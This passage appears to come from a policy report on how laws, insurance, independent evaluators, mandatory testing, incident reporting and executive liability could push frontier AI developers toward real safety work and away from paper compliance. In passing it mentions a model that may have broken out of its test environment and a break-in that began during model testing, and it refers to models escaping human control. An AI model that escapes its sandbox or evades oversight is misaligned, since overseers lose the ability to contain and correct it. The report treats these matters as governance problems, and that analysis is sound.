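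Companies can respond to SB 53 this way because much of it concerns documents. A large developer must review its framework every year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company could meet these deadlines with well-written reports and change nothing else. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, was over what OpenAI's published framework required.

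OpenAI gave up a planned release when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision involved more than paperwork. But it may have had nothing to do with SB 53. Showing that the law has changed behaviour would require finding a decision that a company would have made differently without the law.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, so their decisions offer a different kind of evidence about how managers respond to new rules. Meta refused in 2025, complaining that the code went beyond what the AI Act required, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta could have signed for the good publicity if the code had demanded nothing of it, so its refusal suggests that it expected a burden, although that burden may have come from the chapters on copyright and transparency. The companies that signed may have expected to do real work, or may have hoped that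 regulators would be satisfied with less.

From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers, which will make it harder to comply only on paper. No other state had required such audits when the governor signed the law in July 2026. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework. They should catch a developer that ignores a strong framework, but they may have to pass one that fully follows a weak framework. In California, the effect of SB 53 depends largely on what the state accepts as compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

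### Staying just below the threshold

A rule that applies only above a certain size gives firms a reason to stay smaller. In France, where several labour laws apply from 50 employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Some of those firms had presumably stopped hiring, though others may have under-reported their staff.

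SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois has adopted the same thresholds. Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days in the third quarter of 2026, so the leading companies can't avoid the revenue threshold. Splitting themselves up wouldn't help, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

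A newer company has more room to avoid or delay the heaviest duties. A lab with rich investors and nothing to sell could train a model of any size without taking them on. A lab whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not take them on until January 2028, and AI moves fast enough that it could release several models in the meantime.

The computing threshold is easier to adjust to. A company that planned to use 5 per cent more than 10^26 operations could trim the training run and stay outside the law, probably with very little loss in the model's ability. It could also use more computing when customers run the model, which the threshold doesn't count. Either step would help only a company that had never trained a model above the threshold, since one such model is enough to bring a developer under the law.

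A cluster of models just below 10^26 would suggest avoidance, but outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a developer used, and their estimates are too rough to reveal a 5 per cent difference. If larger training runs produce more dangerous models, a company that keeps its run small to escape the paperwork also reduces the danger a little.

The thresholds inside a company's safety framework are easier to avoid than those in the law, because the company sets and applies them itself. Before SB 53, Anthropic loosened its third-level security requirement in the same month that it first used third-level protections. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex on the basis of its own judgement of what the model could do. Neither case proves evasion, since Anthropic may have found its original requirement impractical and OpenAI may have been right about its model. But a company that wanted to avoid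 a costly safeguard would find it easier to make such a judgement than to shrink a training run.

### How a rule can help people who want more safety

So far, this report has treated the company as a single decision-maker looking for the cheapest response. But inside most companies, some people already want to spend more on safety and keep losing the argument. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

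A rule can give safety staff a reason that management accepts. Suppose a safety researcher asks for five more staff because a new model might be dangerous. Managers who want to launch can reply that the danger is remote, and nobody can prove them wrong. If the researcher can say that without those staff the company will miss its next report to the state, managers can still refuse, but they will have to explain the refusal to the company's lawyers. This can work even if the fine is small, because the researcher no longer has to win an argument about how likely a disaster is.

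The evidence on how managers respond to new rules is indirect. Deng and colleagues found that people working on AI in Europe were consistently more aware of its ethical problems than those elsewhere, and often traced their awareness to EU rules, especially the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked staff to rank their concerns, which the review links to existing privacy law. German staff described formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions, which they attributed partly to regulation and partly to client demands.

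Awareness doesn't necessarily lead to spending, and Europeans may have passed a strict privacy law because they already cared about privacy. Still, the pattern is consistent with the manager experiment, in which managers who read about a rule put more of an imaginary budget towards strategy. Whether such spending makes AI safer depends on who gets the money. A new strategy manager might support the researcher's request for staff, or might spend the year writing policies.

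A rule also helps some employees argue for funding more than others. Privacy staff can cite a privacy law, but a colleague worried about a danger that no law mentions has no such support, and may lose money to them if the total budget stays the same. SB 53's reports to the state concentrate on catastrophic risk, so they strengthen the case for work to stop models from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons, but do little for someone who wants to study how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

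If Deng and colleagues are right about the prospect of regulation, its effect should begin before a rule applies. Illinois offers a test because its audit requirement starts almost 18 months after the law was signed. A company that wants only presentable documents can leave most of the work until late 2027. If safety staff are using the law to win resources, they should be hiring well before then, and hiring engineers to run tests as well as people to write reports.

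## Which rules would correct these failures, and what could go wrong?

An audit law can strengthen safety staff who already want to do more, but it does little about managers who sincerely think their model is safe. In *Debiasing through Law* (2006), Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein propose changing what such people believe. Lawmakers often respond to predictable errors by removing the choice, such as by banning a product that people use carelessly. Jolls and Sunstein often prefer to help people judge the danger better, because a ban also restricts those who already judge it well.

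Their main example is a consumer who thinks that accidents happen to other people. A general warning is easy to ignore, so the law could make the manufacturer print a true account of somebody's injury. The story makes the harm easier to recall and therefore seem more likely (the availability heuristic), which offsets the consumer's optimism bias. A similar rule for AI developers could require directors to read a detailed account of a failure at a comparable company before they approve a release.

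Attempts to make people less optimistic about themselves have often failed. In 1995 the psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein tried several methods, such as asking people to think about what put them at risk of a health problem, and none reliably worked. Stories may work better than lists of risk factors, but they can also make people too pessimistic, as Jolls and Sunstein acknowledge.

Accurate beliefs would also only partly solve the problem, because a developer that knows the true risk still spends too little on safety if it would pay for only part of the harm.

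Another way to change beliefs is a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down how it happened. Barkett and colleagues want AI labs to do this before each deployment, so that people have to spell out risks they had been accepting without discussion. Beth Veinott and colleagues tested the method in 2010 on students judging a plan for a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell further after a pre-mortem than after other kinds of criticism. But the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was justified, and the students weren't hoping to launch anything, as staff at an AI lab might be.

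A company could also hand in nearly the same pre-mortem for every model. A regulator could discourage this by keeping each pre-mortem and comparing it with what later went wrong. It would be useful to know, for example, whether anyone at OpenAI wrote down in June 2026 that a model might break out of its test environment.

### Paying for someone else's estimate

Compulsory insurance could work even if managers still thought the danger was remote, because the company would have to pay a yearly premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk.

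Trout, whose employer insures AI, proposes a narrow version. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength. The developer could not use a "captive", an insurer it owns, because a captive has little reason to disagree with its parent.

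Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they did not. Either way, a single specialist insurer would probably cover all the developers. Because it would benefit no matter which developer used its safety research, it would have a reason to fund work that no developer would pay for alone.

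The next table adds a $2 billion insurance policy for the developer that has $10 billion to lose and believes its risk is a third of the true figure. A $50 billion accident would exceed the policy and the developer's own money combined, so the developer would still lose its full $10 billion. In the first case, the insurer knows the true risk and charges a premium equal to its expected loss. In the second, it charges $40 million however careful the developer is.

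| Care per year | Loss the developer expects | Premium that follows care | Total cost | Flat premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $67m | $40m | $107m | $40m | $107m |
| $50m | $33m | $20m | $103m | $40m | $123m |
| $150m | $20m | $12m | $182m | $40m | $210m |

If the premium falls as the developer takes more care, the developer spends $50 million on safety, just as it would with accurate beliefs. With a flat premium, it still spends nothing. Real premiums would be much higher. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million. A higher premium would give companies more reason to take care, as long as careful companies got a proportionate discount.

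Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would charge safer AI companies less, because insurers failed to do the equivalent in cybersecurity. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. But insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most then based premiums on revenue and industry, so customers did not pay less for having better security.

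Insurers also learned less from their own claims than they might have. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) reports that the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because they feared the record would be used in court. Insurers were surprised when ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

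Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate total losses across many customers but, as Trout accepts, little evidence about whether they can tell a careful customer from a careless one. The developer in the table responds only if insurers can make that distinction.

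Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' nervousness in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. A premium based on size may also make a developer hesitate before releasing a model more widely, even if it doesn't reward testing.

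American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, is a closer precedent for Trout's plan than the cyber insurers. It employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what they find. A specialist insurer with a handful of customers could do the same for AI. But a developer may release several new models before its policy is renewed, while a reactor changes little from year to year.

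Existing insurers, however, are seeking to exclude AI damage from business policies. By April 2026 state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An insurance mandate would also need clear rules on when a developer is liable, because an insurer that expects never to pay a claim has no reason to care how safe its customer is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability.

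### Evaluators whom the company does not choose

Regulators need an honest assessment of a model, and so do insurers, who can't set a premium without one. A lab that assesses its own model is prone to motivated reasoning. Outside evaluators could do the assessment instead, but their honesty may depend on who hires them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the figure was 59 per cent when measured independently.

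For two years, researchers put about half of 473 factories under new auditing rules. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The gap remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so hiring more honest people does not explain it. The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

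The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that a common American proposal is too weak. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the lab. Developers also hire their own outside evaluators under the September accord, and a White House group has told them to do so by 31 December.

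California has gone a little further by passing a law to create a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A system like Gujarat's would also collect a fee from each developer and let a public body choose who tests whom. Random assignment is harder when only a few organisations have the skill to do the testing, and some of their staff will have worked for the companies they test. Adding evaluators also gives more people access to a lab's secrets.

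A government can also discourage thorough testing by paying evaluators only when they catch a careless developer, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. Suppose a private evaluator would earn $2 million for each developer it catches, and thorough testing costs it $1 million. Developers that can see the evaluator is thorough will behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million. It would do better to test badly, and developers would then learn that they could be careless.

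They recommend paying the evaluator for every evaluation unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. A thorough evaluator then earns $1 million, while a lax one gets nothing once its failures are discovered. However, the flaw behind a very rare disaster may never be found. The government would have to retest some models, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Two competent teams may also honestly disagree about a model, because no instrument measures its danger the way a probe measures smoke.

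Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can cause too much regulation if the risk turns out to be low. They also find that a market of private evaluators handles uncertainty about risk better than direct government regulation does. But their model has 50 developers and 50 regulators, so it is doubtful that the results apply to an industry with about five frontier labs.

### Making rivals pay for one another

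A company with honest evaluators and accurate beliefs may still rush because a rival is close behind. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes giving each developer a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share.

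If there were five equally risky developers like the one in the worked example, the company responsible for a $50 billion accident would pay its $10 billion, and the other four would pay $10 billion each. A company that spent the extra $100 million a year on care would still save only $40 million of its own expected losses. But it would also save its four rivals a combined $160 million, so they would gain by sharing the cost.

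No single rival would pay the whole $100 million to save $40 million, so the rivals would need an agreement to share the cost. Friedman expects them to set up mutual insurance or share safety technology, as large American law firms have set up mutuals while competing for clients. But AI developers would have to inspect one another's labs to know what they were paying for, and competition law may limit what they can agree. Friedman suggests estimating each company's risk from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. These measures are easy to check, but a careful company would then pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

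The idea comes from American guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the debts of other insurers that fail. In 1997 the economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that insurers owned by shareholders held riskier assets after states set up these funds, but insurers owned by their policyholders did not. One likely reason is that policyholders no longer had to worry about choosing a sound insurer. That reason matters less for AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers who had chosen a developer. Still, the funds evidently did not lead insurers to monitor one another effectively.

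Shared liability would also fail to cover the full cost of the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than all the frontier developers together could pay.

### Testing before release

Mandatory testing addresses rivalry more directly, because no developer can gain time by skipping tests that all of them must pass before release. In the race experiment's payoffs, removing the speed advantage of unsafe moves did more to make safety worthwhile than raising the risk of disaster did. Senator Adam Schiff makes a similar case in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, calling the industry's difficulty "a collective action problem".

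*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before any release |
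| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. None of the three would override stronger state laws. California's governor published similar proposals in November, including state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

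Medicine has the longest experience with such rules. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American official, kept asking for better evidence that thalidomide was safe, so the United States largely escaped a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably improving them. Required testing of AI could likewise prevent serious harm and reduce the number of new products, though a drug's danger is easier to measure.

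An agency can enforce a testing rule only as far as it has people to run or check the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about CAISI, the federal centre that would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The number of tests may be manageable. If five developers each submitted eight models a year and each test occupied one team for six weeks, the agency would need about five teams. Staffing those teams would be harder, because people who know how to test these models can earn far more at the companies that build them. The institute suggests that because there are so few labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

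The other problem is time, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that none of the bills was law and that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would still need the President's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

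Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A company could not get through the waiting period with persuasive arguments, as it might with a badly designed test. But the wait would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones, and it would not ensure that anyone used the time well.

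### Getting warnings to people who can act

Testing rules catch danger at set points, but organisational drift happens between them. Aviation deals with this partly by making it safe to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

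Immunity from penalties can greatly increase incident reporting. Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for aviation in 2001. Danish air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The danger could not have risen that much in a year, so controllers must have been keeping most incidents to themselves. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, because that depends on what managers did with the reports.

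The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would instead compel developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and penalties could reach $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began in a test of models that included an unreleased one, so a firm would have had a good argument for not reporting it.

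A no-fault system has the opposite weakness, since a company might report a failure just to escape liability for it. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting the employee who reports, while leaving the company liable for any harm and letting prosecutors use evidence they find elsewhere. Companies would still worry that a report could lead prosecutors to a case, especially after California used OpenAI's own disclosures in its suit.

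Reports of failures would also strengthen other remedies. Schwarcz and Wolff favour compulsory reporting because regulators and insurers can't learn which safeguards work if companies hide their failures. Congress did not pass a broad cybersecurity reporting law until 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches.

Some dangers come to light only when an employee goes over a manager's head. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than the stock market regulator did. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Most of the named whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities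 as a result.

Rewards could therefore help expose a developer that lied about its tests. They are less useful when an engineer and a manager honestly disagree about a model, because no one has broken a law and the government has no money to recover. Barkett and colleagues' proposal for written replies to objections would help more there. Protection from dismissal matters in both cases. Tam, in *United States*, notes that Connecticut has built its AI safety law around internal reporting and whistleblower protection. But a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks dangerous technical details. If the law named the outside bodies to which staff may speak, staff and companies would both know which disclosures are protected.

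### Making executives answer for safety

A fine falls mainly on shareholders, who may never have heard of the decision that caused it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI company executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

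Banking offers unusually good evidence that personal liability changes behaviour. In nineteenth-century New England, bank managers could lose their own money if their bank failed. New laws on married women's property then protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. A banker's wedding date therefore affected how much his household could lose.

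*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, made riskier loans and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. It found no sign that the extra risk had increased investment in the surrounding counties.

An AI executive differs from those bankers in two ways. First, a banker usually knew when a loan was risky, but an AI executive may not see the danger, just as the managers in Vaughan's account of Challenger did not think they were gambling. Personal liability cannot deter someone who sees no danger, though it might make that person look harder for it. Second, a bank manager's household could cover a fair part of a small bank's losses, but no executive could pay for a $50 billion accident, so the deterrent may have to be the threat of losing one's career or going to prison.

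Requiring executives to sign may achieve little on its own. When American regulators ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts in 2002, investors hardly reacted to who had signed by the deadline. An executive can also ask every subordinate to sign first, and may prefer not to hear about problems that would make signing difficult. That would hide more of the problems that incident reporting is supposed to reveal. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing executives for hiding a known danger or failing to set up proper checks, but not for an honest misjudgement that they disclosed.

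### What if regulators misjudge the risk too?

Officials can be biased, and so can the voters they answer to. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, lists overestimating rare, severe harms among the biases that affect how people judge new technology. A survey in 31 countries found that people in richer and more democratic countries trust AI less. Howell suggests that people there may want regulation before they will trust AI at all, even before anyone knows its effects. But the survey does not show that they overestimate the danger, and low trust can be reasonable.

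Governments can overreact to a vivid event. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed several of its reactors at once and sped up plans to close the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost the country billions of euros a year. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity.

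Fear of blame pushes officials in the same direction. Everyone will know who approved a model that does great harm, but nobody can name the patients who died because officials delayed a model that would have sped up the search for a cure. This objection therefore applies more to a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's than to the other remedies, since officials have to judge each model and can usually protect themselves by saying no.

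The objection is much weaker against incident reporting or random assignment of evaluators, because neither requires an official to guess the chance of a catastrophe and both produce evidence that could correct an exaggerated fear. It also doesn't show that firms should decide alone. A developer's staff usually gain from a release, while officials usually fear being blamed for one, so staff will often be too willing to release and officials too cautious. Lawmakers can also set an expiry date for a rule written soon after an accident, so that someone has to defend it once the memory has faded.

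### Do the leading companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Companies have often used regulation against competitors. When Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they worked with by about 15 per cent, and smaller suppliers lost ground to Google, according to research by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. The fixed cost of a safety rule causes the same problem in AI. A $20 million test would take about 0.03 per cent of revenue from a developer with $68 billion a year, but a fifth from one with $100 million.

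Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes that American labs have been warning about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and which undercut the labs on price. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine but does not want the companies to form "a safety cartel".

An established company can also gain from a weak rule. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also override some state laws. A company worried about 50 different sets of rules has a business reason to want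 this override, whatever it thinks about safety.

These interests are a good reason not to let companies write the rules or choose who enforces them. They also count against any duty that costs a small developer as much as a large one, a concern that the revenue thresholds in SB 53 partly address. But they do not show that a rule is unnecessary. In the race models, even companies that sincerely fear a catastrophe need a binding rule before they can slow down without falling behind, so we would expect the industry to support one whether its motives are good or bad. A better test is whether a company still supports a rule after lawmakers add the parts that would burden it most, such as evaluators it cannot choose.

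### When a safeguard turns into paperwork

Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone will be enough, because organisations can drift towards disaster while following every rule. Pre-mortems and signed certifications are the most vulnerable to this problem, since a company produces them itself and can learn what an acceptable one looks like. Symbolic compliance would leave the risk unchanged and give the board a false sense of security.

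Gujarat's original audit system had this fault. Abolishing the audits would have saved some money without reducing air pollution. The reform kept the audits and got auditors to report more truthfully. The same could be tried on safety frameworks. Every quarter, a public body could pick a few claims at random from each developer's framework, send in people the developer had not chosen, and have them test each claim.
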